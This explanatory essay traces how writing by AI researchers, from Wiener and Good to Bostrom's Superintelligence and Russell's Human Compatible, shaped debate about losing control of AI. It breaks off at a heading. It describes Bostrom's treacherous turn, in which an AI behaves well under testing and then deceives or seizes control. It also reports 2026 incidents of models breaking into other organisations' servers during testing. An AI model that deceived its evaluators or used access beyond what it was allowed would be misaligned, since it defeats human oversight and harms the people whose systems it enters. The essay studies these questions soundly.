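# How public writing by AI researchers shapes the debate about losing control of AI

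## What loss of control means, and who warned of it first

Since the 1950s, some people who build and study computers have warned that machines might act in ways nobody can stop. From 2014 onward, AI researchers and writers close to their field brought this warning to a large audience through books, interviews, essays and open letters. Critics replied that dangerous AI was too distant to deserve attention, that talk of extinction distracted from harms AI was already causing, or that companies warning about their own products were in effect advertising them. Much of this dispute depends on what people mean by "loss of control".

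Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or steer an AI system, whether this happens suddenly or gradually. Official definitions differ on how severe it must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, covers "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", so a single model could meet the definition. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence written for governments, is stricter. Its 2026 definition, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, requires that systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it be "either extremely costly or impossible". *Signals in the Noise* (2026) uses the term much more broadly and counts a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails as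 technically a loss of control. Someone warning about the end of human government and a critic thinking of a misbehaving chatbot can therefore argue about loss of control without actually disagreeing.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that most writers on the subject never define control. They define it as the ability to set goals one could plausibly reach and then to reach them reliably. By this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. If AI disrupted the food supply badly enough, for example, people would lose control of something they care about, even though nobody else had gained control of it. The definition also covers slow versions of the danger, in which economies and states drift away from what people want. It is so broad, however, that Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control in their sense has been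 possible for a long time, and a reader worried about something new may want a narrower term.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. An older name for a system with humane aims was "Friendly AI", and *Why We Need Friendly AI* presents writing human values into a machine's goals as hard but perhaps possible. Alignment and control can exist separately. People may keep control of a badly aligned system as long as they can switch it off, and a well-aligned system might do good things without being under anyone's control.

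Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary and companies have reasons to prefer one over another. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every such task. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. People in the field also share estimates of p(doom), their personal probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. These estimates are harder to compare than they look, because two researchers who both answer ten per cent may have different catastrophes and deadlines in mind.

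### Goals and means

The argument that a very capable AI could be dangerous without anyone designing it to be rests largely on two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. A strong chess player can use the same skill to beat a rival or to lose convincingly to a child, so we can't infer the player's goal from the player's skill. The thesis does not specify how likely engineers are to build a brilliant system with terrible goals, and someone who accepts it can still expect careful training to produce decent goals most of the time.

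Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. A system set to cure a disease and a system set to sell advertising would each do worse if somebody switched it off, so each has a reason to prevent that, even without malice. Stuart Russell later based his argument about off switches on this reasoning, and Nick Bostrom added the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well only while it is too weak to do otherwise.

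The claim is about agents, meaning systems that choose steps toward an end. It doesn't apply to a pocket calculator, which has no plans that switching it off could disrupt. The word "tend" also leaves the strength of the effect open, since a system with a small task and an hour to do it may gain very little from extra resources. Whether the claim applies to advanced AI therefore depends largely on whether such AI will be an agent in this sense or a very good tool, and two men were already disagreeing about that in *Science* in 1960.

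### The first warnings

Before them, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* had raised the idea of machines taking over, and Alan Turing had it in mind when he spoke to The '51 Society, a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester. In that talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), he said he expected that once machine thinking had started, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", but he did not argue why cleverer machines would end up in charge.

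Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), decided to move from secrecy to "the greatest publicity" about the dangers of new technology, according to an autobiographical passage quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017). *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) was adapted from a lecture he had given in Chicago the previous December. In it, he argued against the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does.

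Wiener's counterexample was a program that played checkers. IBM had developed machines that reviewed past games and adjusted how much weight to give factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a machine could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener wrote that it did "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

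That is a weak sense of escape, since the man could still pull the plug. The article's better argument is about time. Wiener grants that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, sooner or later, but they may understand it too late. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall, and someone supervising a machine that works faster than people can follow may not know that it needs stopping until the damage is done. A factory owner who programs a bottle plant for maximum output may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. If an army trains a machine on war games whose scoring leaves out something the country cares about, the machine might win on points in a way that destroys the country. If people cannot interfere once the machine has started, they need to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the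 one they actually want. This is the alignment problem, described in 1960, and it does not require the machine to want anything of its own.

Elsewhere in the same article he is less careful and makes the machine seem much more like someone with a will. He compares intelligent machines to slaves, whose masters want them to be both clever and obedient, and observes that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

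Arthur Samuel was an IBM engineer who wrote a checkers program; a photograph in Burck's (1964) *Fortune* feature, *Will the computer outwit man?*, shows him playing against it in 1959. In *Science* in September 1960, he published a refutation of the idea that machines could have a will of their own. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by the programmer's rules. In his view, anyone who thought otherwise had to believe in magic or think the human will is an illusion. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

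The disagreement between Samuel and Wiener anticipates the later dispute over tools and agents. Samuel saw a machine as an instrument, so a bad outcome was a fault in the instructions or in the person who gave them, and the remedy was better engineering. Wiener could have accepted nearly all of this. In his favourite fable, the sorcerer's apprentice, the broom has no will either. It carries water because the boy told it to, and the boy nearly drowns. The two men disagreed about whether it is reassuring that a machine only follows instructions. Samuel thought it was, because the instructions come from people, but Wiener thought people write bad instructions and find out late.

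Samuel's reply also mentions "subsidiary intentions", which left an opening that later theorists used. Instrumental convergence is a claim about such intentions. A machine need not be programmed to protect itself if protecting itself follows from something else it was programmed to do. Samuel assumed that whatever a machine derives from a harmless purpose will also be harmless, which was true for a checkers program.

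Samuel's view changed very little over twenty years, even as computers got faster. In draft comments on Wiener for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) wrote of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and thought it a disservice to blame computers for human failings. He conceded in the same drafts that machines were taking over tasks Wiener had once thought beyond them, but this didn't change his conclusion because it had never depended on machines being weak.

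Wiener's argument has since changed in the retelling. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press story, says he warned that intelligent machines would pursue "their own objectives". In his article, Wiener worried chiefly that machines would pursue objectives we had stated badly. Samuel's answer applies to the popular version of the argument rather than to Wiener's own.

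I. J. Good, a statistician and a wartime codebreaking colleague of Turing's, gave a reason to expect the change to come fast. In an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he reasoned that a machine good enough at design could design a better machine, which would set off an "explosion" ending in Utopia or in "the extermination of the human race". The famous version of the argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, those could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

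The first step, an ultraintelligent machine designing a better one, follows from Good's definition, but an intelligence explosion requires that step to repeat. Each improvement might be harder than the one before, in which case the process would slow down and stop. Good guessed that once a machine of ordinary human ability existed, spending twice as much might produce an ultraintelligent one.

Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, Barrat points out that people who quote the passage usually drop that condition. Even the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence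 Research Institute, which focuses on this problem, stops the quotation just before it. Barrat also found that Good later changed his mind. In a biographical note for a 1998 award, Good wrote that "survival" should probably read "extinction", since international competition would keep anyone from holding the machines back. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, and it stayed among his papers until after his death.

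Bill Joy (2000) brought the worry to readers of *Wired* in *Why the future doesn't need us*. He discussed robotics alongside genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and saw merit in the idea that people might gradually come to depend on machines they could no longer safely switch off.

### Who counts as an AI researcher

Strictly, an AI researcher is someone who builds AI systems or does technical research on how they work. Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists and clearly fit this definition. Bostrom is a philosopher. Max Tegmark, a leading figure behind the open letters, trained as a physicist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the danger for longer than most, is self-taught. Newspapers tend to call all six AI experts.

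Whether writers have built AI systems affects how readers receive their claims, because few readers can check the technical details and most have to go by who is speaking. Critics fault outsiders for never having built such systems and insiders for having something to sell. In 1960, Samuel had the authority of a builder because he knew what was in the checkers program and Wiener did not. But that knowledge covered only one program and gave him no special insight into what programs would be like in sixty years. He also worked for a company that sold computers. Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, anticipated his critics by describing himself as "more a computer architect than a scientist".

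### What it would mean for a text to have an effect

A book or essay can draw attention to a question, change people's answers to it, or change policy, meaning what governments and companies do. Claims about "influence" often combine these effects, but someone who reads Wiener and ends up siding with Samuel has given the question attention while moving away from Wiener's answer.

The *International AI Safety Report* shows that loss of control can get attention without agreement. It has a section on the subject, and the senior advisers to its first edition included Hinton and Russell as well as Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic. Bengio (2025) acknowledges in the joint introduction that the report's experts "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Policymakers can also act on a risk before people are convinced of it. California's Senate Bill 53 puts loss of control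 among the incidents that developers of the most advanced AI must report, and the European code treats it as a systemic risk, but *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds no common and workable definition of the term in the AI literature.

It is hard to trace any of this to a particular text, because other events usually happen around the same time. According to ABC News, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into another AI company's servers, and within days Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models had hacked into outside organisations during testing. Meta reported a similar case in August. In September two former Anthropic safety researchers went public with their fears, and days later Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down. If a survey that month had found people more worried about AI than in June, the cause could have been the essays,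 the break-ins, or people's experience of using a newer and more capable model at work.

The causes also affect each other. Incidents prompt people to write, and earlier writing shapes how reporters describe the incidents. A reader who had never met the idea of machines escaping control might have taken the July break-ins for ordinary security failures. People also choose what they read, so those who bought an alarming book were probably already more alarmed than their neighbours. Even Wiener's 1960 warning used a new development, Samuel's program, as an example.

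An experiment avoids part of this problem by randomly assigning what people read, then comparing the readers with people who read something else. It can show whether reading an argument for an hour changes someone's opinion that afternoon. But it would hardly detect the effect of a book that has its influence over ten years, through the few readers who go on to advise ministers or found companies.

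## Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence (2014)

*Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. Its author, Nick Bostrom, directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a group at Oxford that studied threats to humanity's survival. Few of the book's main ideas were new. Good had described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and small online groups had argued about superintelligent machines since the 1990s. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) thought Bostrom's contribution was to bring the rigour of analytic philosophy to "a messy corpus of ideas". Bostrom himself wrote that "many of the points made in this book are probably wrong", and added in an endnote that he didn't know which ones.

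### The argument

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considers several ways something much cleverer than people might come about. Engineers might write it as a program, or scan a human brain in enough detail to run the brain as software. People might also make themselves cleverer through selective breeding or gene editing, connect their brains to computers, or organise themselves to work together better. He expected machines to become the most intelligent in the end, and the rest of his argument is about them.

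He then argues that progress would not naturally stop at human level. In his image, the train would probably rush straight through "Humanville Station". The takeoff is his name for the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The speed depends on a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

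Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the amount of effort each further gain requires. Suppose the system can do most of this work itself, so that optimisation power grows in proportion to its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, then d*I*/d*t* = *cI*, where *c* is a constant, and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/*I*, then d*I*/d*t* = *cI*², and intelligence mathematically reaches infinity within a finite time. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows linearly.

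Bostrom thought an explosive takeoff more likely than a slow one. No human-level machine existed, so nobody could measure its recalcitrance, meaning how hard it would be to improve, and he had to argue indirectly. He told Khatchadourian that the brains of a village idiot and a scientific genius are "almost identical". Researchers might therefore spend decades getting a machine to the idiot's level, see nothing alarming, and then find that the genius's level was only a small step further. This argument is suggestive at best, since similar brains could still differ in ways that take engineers a long time to reproduce.

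The speed matters because it affects competition. If a takeoff lasts a few days, the leading project will probably finish before any rival has begun. It could then have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to let it take over the world completely. If the takeoff lasts several years, rivals and governments have time to copy the leader or intervene.

A superintelligence would also need a reason to use such an advantage against people. Bostrom relies on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that it could have almost any goal, and instrumental convergence, which holds that it would seek resources in nearly every case. *Why We Need Friendly AI*, which he wrote with Luke Muehlhauser, gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Even that machine would have a use for the resources people live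 on.

Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It turns everything it can reach into paperclips, or into factories for making them, until there is nothing left for people. According to Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, Bostrom came up with the example because people tend to picture a superintelligence as a very clever mathematician and so credit it with human motives. The paperclip machine might understand perfectly well that nobody wanted this outcome, but that understanding would not make it share people's goals.

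People would presumably test such a machine before releasing it, but Bostrom describes how the tests could fail in a scenario he calls the treacherous turn. A weak AI cooperates until it is strong enough to get away with stopping, and then it stops without warning. In the passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines years in which smarter cars crash less often and smarter military robots kill fewer bystanders, so everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in an isolated environment, watch it behave well, and let it out. Their conclusion, though true of the cars, fails for a system that can recognise a test and has a reason to pass it.

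An AI can make a treacherous turn without having planned it from the start. In one of Bostrom's examples, a system's goal is to make its sponsor happy. While it is weak, the best way to do this is to give useful answers and earn money. Later it becomes clever enough to see that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better, and it hides the idea until the sponsor can no longer stop it. Its goal never changed, and an inspector would have found no plot in the years before it had the idea. Bostrom also considers an AI that deliberately malfunctions in a reassuring way so that the engineers who examine it will trust the next one more.

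This makes the warning difficult to refute, because a safe system and a deceptive one would both pass the tests. Evidence could still bear on it, though, since an AI would have to become good at deception somehow, and earlier, clumsier systems might try it and get caught. Whether engineers get practice at catching deception depends on how long the takeoff lasts.

Bostrom's conclusion depends mostly on the fast takeoff and the decisive advantage. In the argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, the conclusion is that catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion. Its premises include orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the claim that a superintelligence could bring any resource on Earth under its control. Orthogonality and convergence show at most that a badly designed superintelligence would have a motive. To act on that motive irreversibly, it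 must become stronger than everyone else before anyone can correct it. If the takeoff is slow, people get several attempts at fixing bad goals and can use other AI systems to help. They might still lose control gradually, but that is a different argument from Bostrom's. The paperclip example only illustrates the logic, which doesn't depend on the choice of object.

As a remedy, Bostrom suggested telling the AI to pursue the values people would ask for if they were as clever as it is. Pacific Standard's review, *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All*, pointed out that we would know the AI had guessed our values correctly only because it told us so.

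### What the book changed

Khatchadourian calls the book a *Times* best-seller. It ranked seventeenth on the newspaper's list of best-selling science books for August 2014. That month Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", so some of that month's buyers may have heard of the book from him. Bill Gates recommended it in March 2015.

Bostrom had wanted attention, and in an interview, *Letter from Utopia*, he said he also hoped to make enough progress on the problem for others to see specific research projects they could take up. Some of this happened within months. In the first days of January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, Max Tegmark's organisation, held a closed meeting in Puerto Rico, where Bostrom spoke to AI researchers and legal scholars. On 12 January the institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI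 "robust and beneficial". More than 150 people signed at first, including Musk, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and Google's Peter Norvig. A longer document published with the letter summed up the problem of control as "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?" It also covered superintelligence, self-driving cars, weapons, privacy and jobs.

People could sign the open letter without agreeing with Bostrom. Tegmark was looking for common ground between those who feared superintelligence and those who thought the press was maligning their field. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, signed even though he had called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". The signatures are good evidence that researchers thought safety worth studying, but little evidence of how many accepted the book's argument.

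Musk then pledged ten million dollars for AI safety research. Academics applied for the money, and Bostrom's institute helped judge the proposals. The pledge is the clearest link between the book and a practical outcome, since Musk had publicly recommended the book five months earlier. But he also sat on the Future of Life Institute's scientific advisory board and could have heard the same arguments from several other people.

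The book's influence on the founding of OpenAI is harder to establish. Musk and Sam Altman were among the company's founders in December 2015, and Altman had written earlier that year that *Superintelligence* was the best thing he had read on the risks of AI. The book was evidently on their minds, but the company might have existed without it. If the book did contribute, its warning helped to interest people in superintelligence who then set out to build very capable AI themselves.

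Some of the concern was older than the book. Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek published a warning in the *Independent* on 1 May 2014, two months before the book came out, although Khatchadourian writes that Hawking echoed the book's warning. Earlier that year, Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, had made an ethics board a condition of selling it to Google. He said that he and his co-founders had felt this way "for a long time", according to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Bostrom had been writing about the subject since the 1990s, so some of these people may have read his earlier papers.

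Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, is probably the bigger rival explanation. A few years before the Puerto Rico meeting, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had brought AI researchers together at Asilomar in California to discuss similar worries. Bart Selman, one of the organisers, remembered the mood as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". By the time of the Puerto Rico meeting, deep learning had transformed speech and image recognition. In October 2014 the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio predicted that machines would need at least twenty more years to describe the content of a picture. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs. Researchers who saw this progress had good reason to reconsider their views even if they had not read Bostrom's book.

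### Overpopulation on Mars

Many AI researchers thought the alarm came much too early. Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, was by then chief scientist of Baidu, the Chinese search company. On 2 February 2015, in an interview with Garling (2015), *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks*, he called the hype about "evil killer robots" an "unnecessary distraction" from the threat to jobs. Later that month he told Splinter, in a comparison people still quote, that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars.

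Ng said that in hundreds of years people may have settled Mars and pollution there may be killing them, which would make the problem urgent, but that today "it's just not productive to work on that". He said evil AI might likewise come in hundreds or thousands of years. He also had a technical reason for thinking it was far away. Translation programs had been trained on more matching English and Chinese text than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way, and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas".

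Ng repeated the comparison to Higginbotham (2016) in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, saying he didn't object to committees studying the danger but didn't want to sit on one. He later told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that talk of evil AI was covering up the loss of jobs. This distraction criticism could be right even if superintelligence were only a few years away.

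The point about productivity is stronger than the point about dates. In 2015 nobody knew how an advanced AI would work, and researchers could easily have spent years working on the safety of designs that nobody would ever build. But overpopulation develops visibly over generations, whereas Bostrom was worried about a problem that might arrive suddenly and take a long time to solve. Two defenders of early research made this argument in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). They expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to, but still wanted to start because they thought making it safe would take several decades of research and coordination.

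Ng also repeatedly said that software was not about to become sentient, but Bostrom's argument did not require sentience, since the paperclip machine need not feel anything. Etzioni had a better objection, which *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes. He said the popular fear is wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". This is Samuel's old view of the machine as an instrument, and it challenges the assumption that a superintelligence would be an agent at all. Bostrom replied in the *New Yorker* that even a system built only to answer questions might have agent-like processes inside it.

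Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, took a milder position than Ng. According to the 2015 online discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI), LeCun said that human-level AI was not near but would raise important issues once it was. Until then, he said, people should talk about it but not act.

### Two polls of experts

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of four groups of researchers, conducted in 2012 and 2013, which Bostrom used in his book. Respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median estimates were a 10 per cent chance by 2022, a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. On average, respondents put the chance that the long-run effect on humanity would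 be bad or extremely bad at 31 per cent.

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean chance of "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
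| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

Critics of Müller and Bostrom's survey usually object to who replied. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, pointed out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts, while the largest group had attended conferences on AGI and could be expected to think it was coming soon. People who found the idea silly may also have ignored the questionnaire. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to fill it in and called it biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied to do so, but only three did, too few to settle whether non-response had skewed the results.

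The table shows that the complaint affects the estimates of danger more than the estimates of timing. The most-cited authors' date for a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI was ten years later than the AGI group's, but they thought an existential catastrophe only a third as likely. The poll also counts against Bostrom's own argument, which relies most on a fast move from human-level AI to superintelligence. The median respondent saw only a 10 per cent chance of that happening within two years, and among the most-cited authors the figure was 5 per cent.

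Etzioni ran his own poll in March 2016 through the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional body. Of the 193 AAAI fellows polled, all senior researchers, 80 replied. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), he quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and asked a single question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose never. Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away was beyond the foreseeable horizon.

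The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016). They noted that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell had himself answered the poll with "more than 25 years", and Etzioni counted him among the unworried. By the same logic, they wrote, we could ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They argued that the headline might as well have been that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. They also quoted Bostrom's statement that it was "no part of the argument" that a breakthrough was close.

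Etzioni had accused the pessimists of forgetting AI's benefits, such as fewer car accidents. Dafoe and Russell replied that an engineer who studies meltdowns has not forgotten that nuclear power produces electricity. They also warned against confident predictions about timing. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than a day later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

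They were right about the headline, because a poll about dates can't show that people see no threat. But they overstated Bostrom's evidence when they wrote that he had surveyed the 100 most-cited researchers and that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad outcome. Only 29 people responded, so more than half could be as few as 15. Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said time would settle the rest.

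In January and February 2017, Walsh put Müller and Bostrom's question to a larger sample. The median year for a 50 per cent chance was 2061 among the 200 AI researchers who replied, 2065 among 101 robotics researchers, and 2039 among readers of a news website. The readers' median was almost the same as that of Müller and Bostrom's respondents. The results supported the suspicion that the earlier sample had been unusually optimistic about progress.

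### The dates, seen from December 2026

Etzioni's fellows were right about the first ten years, which ended in March 2026 without a superintelligence, and there still isn't one by Bostrom's definition. The best models prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they do not surpass the best people in practically every field, as his definition requires. A superintelligence built before March 2041 would prove the fellows who answered "more than 25 years" wrong. It is too early to judge their answer or the median of 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's poll.

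The sceptics' looser remarks look wrong now. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford pioneer of the field, told the *New Yorker* in 2015 that AI was "eons away". Etzioni told the magazine that nobody responsible would predict "anything remotely like A.I." within five to ten years. Within ten years, hundreds of millions of people were talking to AI systems. In 2016 he told Inverse about a contest in which none of 8,000 teams could build a program that scored above 60 per cent on the multiple-choice part of a school science test for 13- and 14-year-olds. Current models can easily pass such a test. Ng saw no realistic path from the software he worked on to anything dangerous, yet today's models use deep learning, the same family of methods. He was partly right that new ideas were necessary, but they took years rather than centuries to arrive.

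Bostrom avoided most of this by declining to give a date. In *Superintelligence* he joked that the expected arrival of human-level AI had been receding "at a rate of one year per year" since the 1940s. He did think the medians in his expert polls gave too little weight to distant dates. On present evidence, the skewed sample of 2012–2013 looks closer to the truth than Walsh's larger and better one. That doesn't mean the AGI enthusiasts had better reasons, because people who join a field expecting it to succeed soon will look far-sighted if it does, whatever their reasons were.

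Bostrom's account of how AI would progress has held up less well than his caution about timing. He thought researchers might see nothing alarming until AI was a single step from superintelligence. Instead, AI has improved in public for a decade, causing plenty of alarm. Several companies have models within months of one another, and none has anything like a decisive strategic advantage. However, his takeoff scenario begins only at human-level AI, so this evidence counts against the build-up he described but doesn't test the takeoff itself. The Riemann hypothesis scenario is also untested. A proof produced with AI arrived in November 2026, and no machine seized the world's resources to find it, but Bostrom and Muehlhauser were writing about a superintelligence with no other goal, which nobody has built.

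Bostrom never wanted AI development stopped for good. In 2015 he told AI researchers at the Royal Society that it would be "tragic" if machine intelligence never reached its full capacity. In his next book on AI, *Deep Utopia* (2024), he supposed that people had solved the problems raised in *Superintelligence* and asked what they would then do with their lives.

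## Stuart Russell's Human Compatible (2019)

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, published *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* in October 2019, having already defended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* against Etzioni. Dihal (2020), in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, credits Russell with two main achievements. In 1998 he pioneered inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what people want from what they do, and with Peter Norvig he wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook since 1995. Critics could not object, as they could with Bostrom, that he was a philosopher who had never built an AI system.

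Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, thought the book was valuable whatever was in it, because it was "crystallized proof" that top scientists now took AI safety seriously (*Book Review*, 2020). He also thought the tone mattered. Bostrom had discussed machines that put everyone into cryostasis or turn the Earth into computing material. Russell mostly wrote about Robbie, a household robot who shops for food and books appointments for a woman called Harriet. Russell's book also covers the stranger possibilities, but it leads up to them with Facebook, biased algorithms and self-driving cars, and Alexander could imagine his mother nodding along to all of it.

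Russell also claimed less than Bostrom. His argument assumes only that progress continues, even gradually, until machines are more capable than people, so someone who rejected Bostrom's account of an intelligence explosion could still accept Russell's warning. This makes it hard to tell how much of the warmer reception was due to Russell's standing, since an unknown author with the same examples and claims might have sounded reasonable too.

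Russell's standing didn't persuade his colleagues, and the NZ Herald described him as "something of an outlier in the AI community". It didn't protect him from the press either. Dihal retells a story from the book in which Russell guessed, off the record at a World Economic Forum meeting, that superintelligence might arrive within his children's lifetime. Less than two hours later, the *Daily Telegraph* had published an online article with pictures of rampaging Terminator robots.

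### King Midas and the gorillas

Russell criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it as well as it can. His own textbook taught this model, so he was partly criticising his own work. King Midas got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold, including his food and his family. The Computing Community Consortium reports that Russell later compared this to a system told to maximise clicks on a web page without regard for anything else. Wiener had made the same point in 1960 about the bottle factory.

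The gorilla problem is about the power that comes with intelligence. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival depends on human decisions because people are more intelligent. Video Highlight's *3 principles for creating safer AI*, a summary of a talk Russell gave in 2017, describes the problem as whether it is wise to create something smarter than ourselves. The comparison gives no reason to think machines would treat us badly, and it is imperfect because we can design the machines, while gorillas had no chance to design us. Russell relies on the story of King Midas for the rest of his argument, which is that a more powerful machine is dangerous if we have given it the wrong objective, and he thinks we are unable to write down the right one.

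Russell's main present-day example is weaker than he suggests. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article adapted from the book, he wrote that social media algorithms had learned to manipulate people's preferences, "with disastrous consequences for democratic systems". Alexander pointed to studies finding that YouTube's recommendations did not tend to radicalise viewers, though he had heard that older versions were worse. Clicks were probably still a bad objective, but that does not establish how much damage they did.

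In the article, Russell also answered Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars. He made the familiar case for starting early, and he argued that Ng had chosen the wrong comparison because the world was already spending heavily on more capable AI. Russell compared this to moving the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

### The remedy

Russell proposes three principles for AI designers. The machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and it should learn about them from human behaviour. Such a machine would treat an order as evidence of what a person wants. Alexander imagines a robot that has been told to make paperclips and starts turning its owner's dog into them. The owner shouts and lunges for the off switch. A machine built on the standard model would treat this as an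 obstacle to making paperclips, while Russell's machine would conclude that it had misunderstood the order and let the owner switch it off.

Learning preferences this way is difficult even in simple cases. In an example from the book, a robot has good evidence that someone values paperclips at 80 cents, but the person actually values them at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. No amount of evidence will teach the robot this if it never considered the possibility, but if it considers every possibility, it can't generalise from anything it sees. Russell admitted that there was "no working example" of a system that solved this problem.

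### The off-switch game

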